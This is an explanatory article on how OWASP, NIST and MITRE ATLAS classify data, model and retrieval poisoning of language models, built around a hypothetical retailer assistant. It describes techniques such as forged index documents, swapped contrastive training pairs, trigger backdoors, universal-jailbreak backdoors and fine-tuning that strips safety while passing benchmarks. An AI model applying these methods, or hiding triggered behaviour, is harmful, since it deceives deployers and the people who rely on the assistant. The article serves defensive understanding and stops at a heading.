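# How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS separate pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding poisoning

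## What are pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding, and where can each be tampered with?

In AI security, poisoning is tampering with the data or the model behind an AI system so that the system later misbehaves. An attacker might plant text on a website in the hope that a developer will scrape it for training, upload a doctored model to a public repository, or leave a false document where a company's chatbot will look it up. Three public reference works name and sort these attacks: the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP); the report AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of text-generating model that powers chatbots. Developers build an LLM in stages, and different people can reach each stage, which makes these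 attacks hard to sort.

### From web text to a working assistant

A retailer that wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions will most likely rent or download a foundation model and adapt it, rather than train a language model from scratch. A foundation model is a pretrained model on which many organisations build applications. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's AI 100-2, that in generative AI separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. The retailer's assistant therefore depends on data collection and training that the retailer did not see.

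Pretraining is the first of these stages and by far the largest. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Each wrong guess slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the developer's computing power. Nobody can commission that much text, so developers take it from the web. A main source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly archives billions of pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how developers process the raw archive into cleaner collections such as the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus.

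*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual cleaning steps: extracting plain text, removing duplicate addresses and documents, and selecting for safety and ethical constraints. None of these steps establishes who wrote a page or why. Strangers control the content of the pages a developer chooses, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to influence the model. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, even after the developer has chosen its sources. The retailer usually has no way to check for this, because even a company that releases a model's parameters, which makes the model "open-weight", may keep the training data to itself.

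Pretraining produces a base model that continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning, later training on smaller, chosen datasets, teaches it to do so. Vassilev and colleagues use the pipeline of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as their example. The developer first trained the base model on a small set of high-quality ideal answers, a step called instruction tuning. In the next step, preference training, people compared answers, and the developer trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The assistant then generated answers to a set of prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters towards answers with a higher predicted reward. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes later pipelines as increasingly elaborate combinations of the same ingredients.

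All of this changes parameters, though sometimes indirectly. InstructGPT's developer kept the reward model, but a dishonest comparison can still distort that model, which then trains the assistant. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers attacks that work this way, as well as attacks that plant crafted examples in instruction data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that an outsider can reach pretraining data simply by putting content on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to some component that ordinary web participants lack. This distinction is useful but slightly too simple. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, developers may deliberately gather instruction and preference data from many people, and some of those people may be hostile. OWASP's *LLM03*, the 2023 entry on training data poisoning, adds the case of an application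 that trains on what its users type, where an attacker needs only a customer account.

The retailer may now do its own fine-tuning, say on past conversations between customers and support staff. It controls this data, so the people who could tamper with it are its employees, its contractors and the customers whose conversations are included. Often the retailer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of an existing model. If it downloads the model or a ready-made adapter, it also depends on whoever made the file and on the repository that hosts it. Outside data, models, adapters and software together form the AI supply chain.

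The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is not always sharp. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the stages that developers have added between them. One Apple model was trained on 6.3 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, then on 1 trillion tokens with less low-quality web text and more code and mathematics, then on 100 billion tokens of long sequences. Yi-Lightning's developers introduced some instruction tuning in its last pretraining stage, which made up 12.5% of all the model's tokens. A malicious instruction example in that stage would count as pretraining poisoning if classified by when it was used, but as fine-tuning poisoning if classified by the kind of data.

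After training, the assistant still has no information about the retailer's returns policy. The common way to supply it is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retailer puts its policies, product manuals and delivery terms into an index. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's parameters do not change. If the retailer changes the policy, it replaces one document and the next answer can reflect the change.

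The retailer owns this index but may have written only some of the text in it. Suppliers provide product descriptions, customers write reviews, and the system may also fetch web pages. Anyone who can add or edit one of these texts can influence the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control and distinguish it from training data control (inserting or modifying training samples) and model control (modifying parameters).

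### How text becomes an embedding

The index uses embeddings to match a question with documents that may share few of its words. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a piece of text, so a program can find similar texts by comparing their vectors. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the procedure. A program splits the text into tokens, and a neural network computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. The program then condenses these into one vector of fixed length for the whole text. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) compares ways of condensing them, including averaging all the token vectors and keeping only the last, which can reflect all the earlier tokens in a model that reads from left to right.

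Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a customer types "refund deadline", and the network gives the two words the vectors (5, 1) and (3, 5). Their average is (4, 3). Many systems then scale the result to length 1. The length of (4, 3) is √(16 + 9) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the question's embedding, (0.8, 0.6).

The system has already done the same for every document in the index. It compares the question's vector with each document's vector by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length 1 with two numbers each, this is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. Two vectors score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

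| Document in the index | Stored vector | Similarity to (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Opening hours | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Forged notice about refund deadlines | (0.72, 0.69) | 0.58 + 0.41 = 0.99 |

The forged notice in the third row ranks first, so if the system passes on only the best match, the model receives the notice instead of the genuine returns policy. The forger did this without access to the model, by writing a text close to a question that customers were likely to ask and getting it into the index.

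### Three things called "embedding"

A language model contains a table with one vector per token, which it uses to turn the input into numbers before the first layer. These vectors are also called embeddings. They are parameters that pretraining sets and fine-tuning may change, with no separate embedding stage to attack. To influence them, an attacker has to poison training data or alter the model file, as with any other parameter.

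An embedding model is something else: a network that someone has trained to compute one vector for a whole text. It often starts life as a language model. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, describes such a conversion, in which the developers retrained the complete model and had about 1.2 million pairs of related texts to do it with. The method is contrastive training. In one common form, each example consists of a text *s*, a related text *s*⁺ and an unrelated text *s*⁻. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

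$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f(s,\,s^+)}}{e^{f(s,\,s^+)} + e^{f(s,\,s^-)}}$$

where *f* is the cosine similarity. Take the customer's question as *s*, the returns policy as *s*⁺ and the opening hours as *s*⁻. With the similarities from the table the loss is about 0.53, and training lowers it by moving the question closer to the policy and further from the opening hours. If an attacker swaps the two documents in the training example, the loss is about 0.89, and training pulls the question towards the opening hours instead. Enough examples of this sort could spoil the search for a whole class of questions although nobody had touched a document in the index. This is ordinary training data poisoning, aimed at a second model that the retailer may well have downloaded without much thought.

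"Embedding" also refers to the stored vectors of the indexed documents. The embedding model produces these vectors, and adding one involves no training. An attacker can tamper with them by planting or editing a document. An attacker with write access to the database can also alter the vectors directly.

Each kind of tampering needs a different repair. The retailer can delete a forged document in a minute. If the embedding model is bad, the retailer has to replace it and recompute every stored vector. Damage to the language model's own parameters may require retraining, which a company that rents the model cannot do. A phrase like "embedding poisoning" doesn't specify which of the three was tampered with. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, for instance, lists embedding as a stage after pretraining and fine-tuning and explains it only as converting text into numerical vectors, which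 fits all three.

### Four terms for the attacks

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines it as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, at any stage of training. That data can be web text, instruction examples, preference comparisons or the pairs used to train an embedding model.

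In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's parameters or supplies a maliciously built model. The same event can be both data poisoning and model poisoning. If a laboratory unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and releases the result, the laboratory has suffered data poisoning, and the retailer that downloads the model has received a poisoned model. The definition of a poisoned model in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes both models whose weights (the parameters) were changed directly and models trained on poisoned data.

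Retrieval poisoning means placing malicious content in data that a RAG system indexes. The model's parameters stay unchanged, as with the forged notice. MITRE's definition of *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and hidden instructions to the model. For example, a planted "product review" might contain instructions for the assistant to send customers to a fraudulent payment page.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The retailer's assistant might answer normally for months and then approve any refund when a message contains a certain odd phrase. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use or staff would notice, and its rarity means routine tests are likely to miss it. The term refers to the result, whatever method the attacker used. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning training data or by changing a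 model directly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* even applies the term to attacks that involve no training and rely on a very small number of poisoned entries in a RAG database.

### Who publishes the three frameworks, and for whom

OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software weaknesses developers have used for years. It describes its Top 10 for LLM Applications as a "standard awareness document" for developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build applications on language models, a group that includes the retailer's own technical team. The document ranks ten risks and gives examples and recommended measures for each. Steve Wilson, then at the security company Contrast Security, contributed the first version in 2023, and further editions followed for 2025 and in August 2026. OWASP (2026) reports that for the latest edition the project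 tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, and the two sometimes differed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the top-ranked risk, prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend), would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. A high rank therefore reflects how much attention practitioners think a risk deserves, not how often it occurs. The list reflects a broad professional consensus but has no legal force.

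NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues a terminology report. Its six authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the US and British government institutes for AI safety and security. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but do not rank the attacks. The report is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and it also offers a common vocabulary for writers of other standards and guides. Its guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends too much on how the system is used.

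MITRE operates federally funded research centres in the United States. Its ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a catalogue of what attackers do, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional cyberattacks. Its two main levels are tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as initial access or persistence, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. MITRE (2023) says that security analysts and AI developers can use the catalogue to assess threats and stage trial attacks on their own systems, and that it draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. Each technique now has a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, with contributions from companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.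 A technique's name or definition may therefore change from one month to the next. Use of ATLAS is voluntary too.

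## What changed in OWASP's poisoning entry between 2023 and 2026?

OWASP has published its poisoning entry in three editions of the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The first covered training data, the second added tampered models, and the third added the documents that a system retrieves. OWASP named and defined the pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding stages in 2023, but it has never divided the entry by stage.

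| Edition | Poisoning entry | Where poisoning can happen | Supply chain entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, 16 October 2023 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | Pretraining, fine-tuning, embedding | LLM05 |
| 2025 edition, 18 November 2024 | LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | The same three, plus models from shared repositories | LLM03:2025 |
| 2026 edition, 3 August 2026 | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | All of these, plus retrieval | LLM04:2026 |

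The first two dates come from the revision history in the PDF of the 2025 edition (OWASP, 2024), and the third comes from the download page (OWASP, 2026). The number in each identifier is the entry's rank, so it changes when the ranking does. "LLM04" meant denial of service in 2023 and poisoning in the 2025 edition, and it now means supply chain. If the retailer's security team wrote "LLM04: covered" in a questionnaire last year, a reader today could take it as an assurance about suppliers. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, advises teams to record the edition with every finding.

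### Training Data Poisoning, 2023

In its 2023 entry, OWASP defined poisoning as manipulating data used in pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding in ways that introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. It defined pretraining as training a model "based on a task or dataset", which could describe almost any training. It defined fine-tuning as adapting an existing model to a narrower subject or goal with a curated dataset, typically pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and embedding as converting text into vectors.

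In 2023, OWASP treated embedding as another stage of training. Its definition mixes up two of the things called embedding. OWASP wrote that the vectors can be used to train a language model, which suggests the table of token vectors inside the model. It also wrote that a neural network already trained on a large body of text typically produces them, which suggests a separate embedding model. Neither description mentions searching an index. In OWASP's first example, a competitor writes malicious documents aimed at a model's pretraining data, fine-tuning data or embeddings, and the victim model then trains on the false information, so the example doesn't clearly cover a forged document in the retailer's index.

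OWASP used the stages to set the entry's scope but made little further use of them. It said they have "unique and sometimes shared attack vectors" but did not sort the attacks by stage. Two of the attacks it named, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning, are mainly a danger to pretraining because they exploit the way developers collect text from the web. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys domains on a dataset's list of web addresses. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site just before someone takes the snapshot that developers will train on. OWASP attached both attacks to the example that covers all three stages. It noted that two other examples, unverified data and poorly restricted infrastructure, can occur at any stage.

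The one exception is that OWASP described attacks on internal or third-party data for fine-tuning and embedding as the most common case for developers of language models. It gave no figures, so this is a practitioner's judgement, but it is useful to a company like the retailer that fine-tunes a model it did not pretrain.

The 2023 entry also covers events without an attacker. In one example, a user unknowingly feeds confidential data into training and the model later reveals it to somebody else, which most people would call a leak. Another case overlaps with prompt injection. A hostile message to a chatbot is an injection when the customer sends it, and it becomes poisoning if the company later trains on its chat logs without filtering them.

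### Data and Model Poisoning, 2025

The most visible change in the 2025 edition was the new title, but the edition also covers the stages in less detail. OWASP cut the definition of each stage to a few words: learning from general data, adapting models to specific tasks, and converting text into numerical vectors. It replaced the remark about attack vectors and the judgement about which attacks are most common with a statement that understanding the stages helps identify where vulnerabilities originate. It assigns none of the examples that follow to a particular stage. OWASP even moved split-view and frontrunning poisoning further from their stage by describing them as techniques that exploit "model training dynamics", although they exploit the gap between choosing a source and downloading it.

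OWASP added a paragraph on models shared through repositories and open-source platforms. It describes two dangers that have little in common.

One is malware inside the model file. Developers often save models as pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Loading a doctored file can run the attacker's code on the engineer's computer, even if the model itself behaves normally. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, describes a related case from May 2026. A repository reached first place among trending models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, with roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Its loading program fetched software that stole passwords saved in browsers.

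The other danger is a backdoor. OWASP used the term in 2023 without explaining it. In 2025 it explained the term and added a scenario in which a trigger lets an attacker bypass authentication, extract data or run hidden commands.

OWASP doesn't define "model poisoning", the term it added to the title. The entry opens by defining data poisoning and presents malware in model files as a risk beyond data poisoning. The most obvious kind of model poisoning, editing the parameters directly, appears only in the reference list, as a link to PoisonGPT. In that demonstration, the company Mithril Security altered a language model to spread false news and put it on Hugging Face. OWASP described the attack in its Supply Chain entry instead.

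OWASP also did not explain why it had changed the entry. The project leads' letter at the front of the PDF discusses four other entries but not poisoning. Two of those four, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, were new. OWASP created the latter because its community had asked for guidance on securing RAG.

The 2023 entry already covered three stages, pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding, and the 2025 entry kept them. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* instead says that poisoning had been strictly a training risk until the 2025 edition extended it to pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval from external sources. Respan similarly explains the new title by saying that poisoning was no longer confined to training. The 2025 entry mentions retrieval only among its recommended measures, as a way to reduce false answers. The retailer's forged notice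 about refund deadlines was easier to place under the new vector entry than under the new poisoning entry.

A Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 entry lists a fourth stage after embedding: transfer learning, the reuse of a pretrained model for a new task. The published PDF and OWASP's own web page list only pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding. The translation differs from them in other ways too, including an extra recommended tool and an extra link to an OWASP page on transfer learning attacks, so the translator probably worked from another revision of the text. The difference matters little because fine-tuning is the usual way to reuse a pretrained language model for a new task, so a transfer learning stage would have largely repeated the fine-tuning stage.

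### What the 2026 edition added

Vectra AI quotes the 2026 entry from OWASP's source repository. OWASP now defines the risk as a class of "attacks and failures" in which an adversary "(or unsafe process)" manipulates data or model artifacts, meaning the files that make up a model. This definition explicitly covers accidents, which earlier editions included through their examples. OWASP adds that poisoning in current systems is not limited to training data "in the traditional sense".

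According to Respan, the entry now covers any point at which a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and specifically names pretraining, fine-tuning, embedding creation, retrieval augmentation and model distribution. Only retrieval is new. The 2023 edition already covered pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding, and OWASP added model distribution in the 2025 edition. Adding retrieval matters because poisoning no longer has to involve training, as it did in 2023 even for embedding. The retailer's forged notice now fits the poisoning entry although no model has learned anything from it. It also still fits Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which OWASP kept as a separate entry.

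The second addition is fine-tuning subversion, which Respan describes as using the tuning process to remove a model's safety behaviour or install targeted triggers. It differs from poisoned fine-tuning data in who does the training. If somebody plants false answers in the retailer's support conversations, the retailer unknowingly trains its model on bad data. In fine-tuning subversion, the attacker trains the model on data that produces the behaviour they want, and the victim is whoever uses the model afterwards.

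OWASP had described such an attack in the 2025 edition, under Supply Chain. An attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove key safety features and perform very well on insurance. The attacker also tunes it to score well on safety benchmarks while responding to a few narrow triggers, then publishes it on Hugging Face. Buyers who trust the benchmark scores install it. Checking their own training data would not help, since the damage comes from data they never see.

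OWASP put fine-tuning subversion inside Data and Model Poisoning, as Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) both report. It was the best candidate for a separate entry, because it belongs to one stage and has its own kind of attacker. According to Respan, OWASP kept it there because thin new categories would have splintered the list for no gain. OWASP also added other new risks to existing entries, putting instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection and insecure code from programming assistants under Improper Output Handling. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, calls this consolidation the right editorial choice.

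A single poisoning entry probably makes sense for a list of ten. Separate entries for pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding would have pushed two other risks off the list, and most readers of an awareness document want to know that poisoning exists before they learn its varieties. The single entry is less useful to people who use the identifiers to file and track problems. At the retailer, "LLM05:2026" could refer to a web page that a model developer scraped three years ago, a downloaded adapter, last month's support conversations or a document in the index. The security team can't tell from the identifier whether to delete a file or replace the model.

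OWASP made its cross-references to other frameworks, which might have supplied the missing detail, less specific. The 2025 entry linked to a specific ATLAS technique, then called Backdoor ML Model. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces such links with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. Vectra AI found that the appendix's ATLAS mapping for poisoning lists only tactics, which are attackers' broad goals. Invicti's list of the nine includes two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, but not AI 100-2, where NIST classifies poisoning attacks.

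### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Every earlier edition was based on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs, which interviewed Steve Wilson, reports that the project built classifiers to sort the records, of which 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to categorize. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leads did not want a single noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

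A hypothetical example with scores out of ten shows how the incident data's 25% weight can affect the ranking. If risk A gets 8 from the voters and 2 from the incidents, its combined score is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. If risk B gets 6 and 9, it scores 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.75 and ranks above A. If the voters had given B only 5, it would have scored 6 and ranked below A. The incident data can therefore reorder entries that the voters scored fairly close together, or move an entry whose vote and incident scores are far apart, but it can't easily raise an entry that the voters scored very low.

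Poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth because Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more permissions than it needs, rose from sixth to third and pushed both Supply Chain and poisoning down by one. We can therefore infer almost nothing about poisoning itself from its lower rank.

OWASP's announcement and the press and vendor coverage give no count of poisoning incidents, so it is harder to establish what the incidents showed about this risk. These sources focus on prompt injection and misinformation, where votes and incidents disagreed most, and on Excessive Agency, where the two agreed. Mend.io lists poisoning, injection and leakage among the attacker-driven risks that practitioners are attuned to, and contrasts these with a record full of failures that had no attacker. This hints that voters may have rated poisoning higher than the incident data would support.

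Such databases probably also undercount poisoning. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular versions of software, and a corrupted training set is not that kind of flaw. Vectra AI notes that poisoning is almost absent from the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and that the US National Vulnerability Database treats the machine learning supply chain mainly as a matter of unsafe file loading and memory errors. A database built largely from these records would include a malicious pickle file but miss a poisoned web page. The database of AI harms might catch some of what the others miss, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no incident to report. If someone does trigger it, the victim may see only a strange answer and never trace it to the training data.

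Vectra AI also searched several large surveys, including the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook and Stanford's AI Index, and found no estimate of how often poisoning happens. Poisoning's fifth-place ranking is therefore based mostly on what practitioners fear. If OWASP found few incidents, that would be weak evidence that they are wrong.

### Where poisoning ends and supply chain begins

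OWASP has always kept a separate entry for supply chain risks, and it has always overlapped with the poisoning entry. The 2023 summary of Supply Chain Vulnerabilities included threats to the integrity of training data and models. OWASP acknowledged the overlap in the 2025 edition, where *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* notes that the poisoning entry discusses some of the same risks and that the Supply Chain entry concentrates on their supply-chain aspect.

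In practice this means that the Supply Chain entry deals with where a component came from and whether the buyer can trust its origin, while the poisoning entry deals with the tampering and its effects. One event can easily belong to both. The 2025 texts sort the retailer's possible troubles like this:

| What happens to the retailer | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
|---|---|---|
| An employee plants false answers in the support conversations used for fine-tuning | Yes | No |
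| The retailer fine-tunes on a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned | Yes | Yes, as a scenario |
| It installs an adapter that an attacker altered at the supplier | Not mentioned, though the title fits | Yes, as a scenario |
| It downloads a model whose parameters someone has edited | Only through a reference link | Yes, as a risk and a scenario |
| It downloads a model file that contains malware | Yes | Yes, as a scenario |
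| It runs an outdated software library with a known flaw | No | Yes |

The Supply Chain entry gives more detail than the poisoning entry on how poison reaches a model after pretraining. It treats pretrained models and adapters as separate risks. A pretrained model is a black box, so inspecting it offers little assurance that it is safe. It may carry a backdoor from a poisoned dataset or from direct edits to its parameters. An adapter can compromise a sound base model when combined with it, and some systems that run language models let users download adapters and apply them to a model already in use.

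A third risk is collaborative development. People on Hugging Face often merge the parameters of several models into a new one, and OWASP warns that an attacker can use merging to get past review. Format conversion poses a similar risk. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack through a conversion service, which shows that a clean model can be altered after it leaves its developer and before it reaches the retailer.

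Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, don't guarantee where a model came from. An attacker can take over a supplier's account or create one that looks like it. OWASP recounts that after the model WizardLM disappeared from public view, an attacker exploited the demand for it by publishing a fake under the same name that contained malware and backdoors.

For 2026, OWASP extended the Supply Chain entry to cover what Invicti calls artifact-trust failure. Respan explains this as a deployed model turning out not to be what it was presented as. The change makes the division between the entries slightly clearer. With the doctored insurance model, the malicious fine-tuning now belongs under poisoning, and its false presentation as a safe version of a well-known model belongs under Supply Chain. The problem for the retailer that installed it still falls under two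 identifiers.

### OWASP's other list

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, by contrast, divides tampering into three entries: ML02 Data Poisoning Attack, ML07 Transfer Learning Attack and ML10 Model Poisoning. This second list is a 2023 draft, now at version 0.3, and covers machine learning in general.

Vectra AI uses federated learning to explain why data poisoning and model poisoning are separate. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the parameter changes to a central server. A hostile participant can send harmful changes without poisoning any data, so a defender who inspects datasets will find nothing wrong. The LLM list's combined title obscures that difference. Transfer learning attacks are a third case, in which the danger comes from building a new system on an existing model.

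These entries divide attacks by whether the attacker works through data, a reused model or parameters. This only roughly matches a division by stage. Poisoned web text and poisoned instruction examples would both fall under ML02, although one enters during pretraining and the other during fine-tuning. A single attack can also fall under more than one entry. If a laboratory trains on poisoned web pages and the retailer then fine-tunes the laboratory's model, the laboratory has an ML02 problem, while the retailer, whose assistant has the same backdoor, would look under ML07.

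## Where does NIST place the poisoning of foundation models?

NIST discusses poisoned data and poisoned models under supply chain attacks in AI 100-2, its report on adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data). Like OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, the report's identifiers separate the two but don't separate pretraining from fine-tuning, although the report's text does. One identifier covers poisoned training data at every stage, and another covers maliciously built models that an attacker supplies to others.

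NIST has published two final editions of the report, E2023 in January 2024 and E2025 in March 2025, and released a draft successor in November 2026.

### Five dimensions, with stage in second place

In both editions, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions. Suppose an employee of the retailer plants false answers about refunds in the support conversations that the company uses for fine-tuning. The E2025 scheme would describe the attack like this:

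| Dimension | Main values | The planted refund answers |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Predictive (labels or scores its input) or generative (produces text, images and so on) | Generative |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment | Training |
| Attacker's goal | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | Integrity |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of training data, of the model or of outside resources; ability to send queries | Control of training data |
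| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), minimal (black-box) or something between (gray-box) | Gray-box |

Attackers have four possible goals. An attack on availability disrupts other people's use of the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, such as a false refund deadline. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information. Misuse means getting round the owner's limits on the system.

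Life-cycle stage is therefore a formal part of the scheme, but it mainly separates training from deployment. It distinguishes poisoning from attacks on a finished system, while finer distinctions appear only in the surrounding text. Pretraining and fine-tuning both count as training, so the second row of the table would be the same if the false refund answers had come from a scraped web page instead of a dishonest employee.

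The diagrams don't show the learning stage. Each of the attacker's goals has its own circle, with the attacker's capabilities around the edge and each type of attack attached to the capabilities it requires. A reader looks up an attack first by the property under threat and then by the attacker's access. Vassilev and colleagues add that a reader can "further" categorise an attack by learning stage and by the attacker's knowledge.

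An attacker's capability often helps identify the stage of an attack. An attacker who controls training data must be acting before or during training, but this isn't enough to determine which part of training. Control of the model is even less useful for determining timing, because an attacker can change a model's parameters long after its developer has finished with it.

Some attacks appear in several of the diagram's circles because one technique can serve several goals. An attacker who can insert training data might make the retailer's assistant useless, make it give one specific wrong answer, or plant a phrase that switches off its safety restrictions. The diagram puts these attacks in different places although they use the same access and perhaps occur at the same stage.

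### What changed between the two editions

In E2023, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that generative AI training often consists of "two distinct stages", pretraining and fine-tuning. They focused mostly on pretraining and reported that an attacker could cause targeted failures by poisoning only 0.001% of an uncurated web-scale dataset, or one item in 100,000.

NIST devoted one sentence to fine-tuning, stating that it may also be susceptible to poisoning under the attacker knowledge and capabilities described for predictive AI. The section on predictive AI covers systems such as image classifiers, so it is little help to somebody worried about the poisoning of instruction examples or human preferences.

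Vassilev and colleagues kept the division into pretraining and fine-tuning in E2025 but dropped the words "two distinct stages". They also added a diagram of the InstructGPT pipeline, which splits training into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

In the passage on stages, E2025 replaces the sentence about poisoned fine-tuning data with a warning that models trained or fine-tuned by third parties may be malicious. It moves poisoned fine-tuning data to the supply chain section, which says that data poisoning may also affect instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (the preference training described earlier). E2025 is therefore more specific about the later stages, but it still names them in a single sentence.

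NIST's passages on learning stages leave out embedding in both editions, although OWASP has listed it as a stage since 2023. NIST treats tampering with the documents a system looks up as a deployment attack, carried out by controlling outside resources, and associates it with indirect prompt injection.

After naming the stages, E2025 sorts data poisoning by its effect. Backdoor poisoning might make a word or phrase work as a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on particular queries, for example by making it incorrectly summarise any text that contains a certain word.

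Targeted and backdoor poisoning sound alike because both depend on words in the input, but the same report's account of predictive AI helps to distinguish them. A backdoor attacker needs to control some training data and the later input, to put the same pattern in both, while a targeted attacker needs to control only training data. A targeted attack might make the retailer's assistant give wrong answers whenever a customer asks about warranties, so ordinary customers would set it off. With a backdoor, the assistant might approve refunds after an odd phrase, but someone who knows the phrase would have to type it. Either attack could be introduced in pretraining or fine-tuning.

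A larger change is that E2025 separates data poisoning from model poisoning, which E2023 covered in a single section. In that section, Vassilev and colleagues described attackers who take over web addresses in a dataset and replace the content, and said this could lead to targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Including model poisoning was confusing, because someone who replaces a web page controls data but has no direct access to a model's parameters.

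E2025 has a section for each. Its section on model poisoning covers attackers who offer maliciously designed models for others to build on. E2025 says that this attack requires control over the initial model, and that some backdoors survive when a downstream user fine-tunes it. So the retailer can't assume that training a downloaded model on its own support conversations will remove a backdoor.

### Where the unsafe model files went

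E2023 also had a section on malicious code in model files, which covered pickle and similar formats such as PyTorch and joblib. E2025 has no such section.

This is because Vassilev and colleagues define the subject more narrowly in E2025. They leave attacks that resemble conventional cyberattacks to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Within the supply chain, they cover only attacks that exploit the statistical and data-based properties of machine learning. A pickle file that steals passwords does not need to exploit any such property, because the model inside it can be sound.

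E2025 also changes the list of attacker capabilities for generative AI to match. In E2023 this list included control of source code, which covered both malicious models in public repositories and harmless models wrapped in malicious code. E2025 replaces it with control of the model, the ability to modify parameters. But the predictive AI section of E2025 still mentions suppliers adding "malicious code" to a model as an example of model poisoning.

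OWASP had moved in the opposite direction four months earlier by adding malware in model files to its poisoning entry. A retailer that downloads such a file could report it as LLM04:2025 under OWASP's scheme but would find no matching attack type in NIST's current index.

NIST still warned about these files in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation about the new edition, which covers them as "model delivery attacks". The slides also give a good reason for keeping them separate from model poisoning. A scanner can look for executable code in a file, but Vassilev calls the weights "meaningless to scan" because the numbers alone don't show how the model behaves. After a clean scan, the retailer would know that the file is probably safe to open, but not whether the assistant has a backdoor.

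### Why poisoning comes under supply chain

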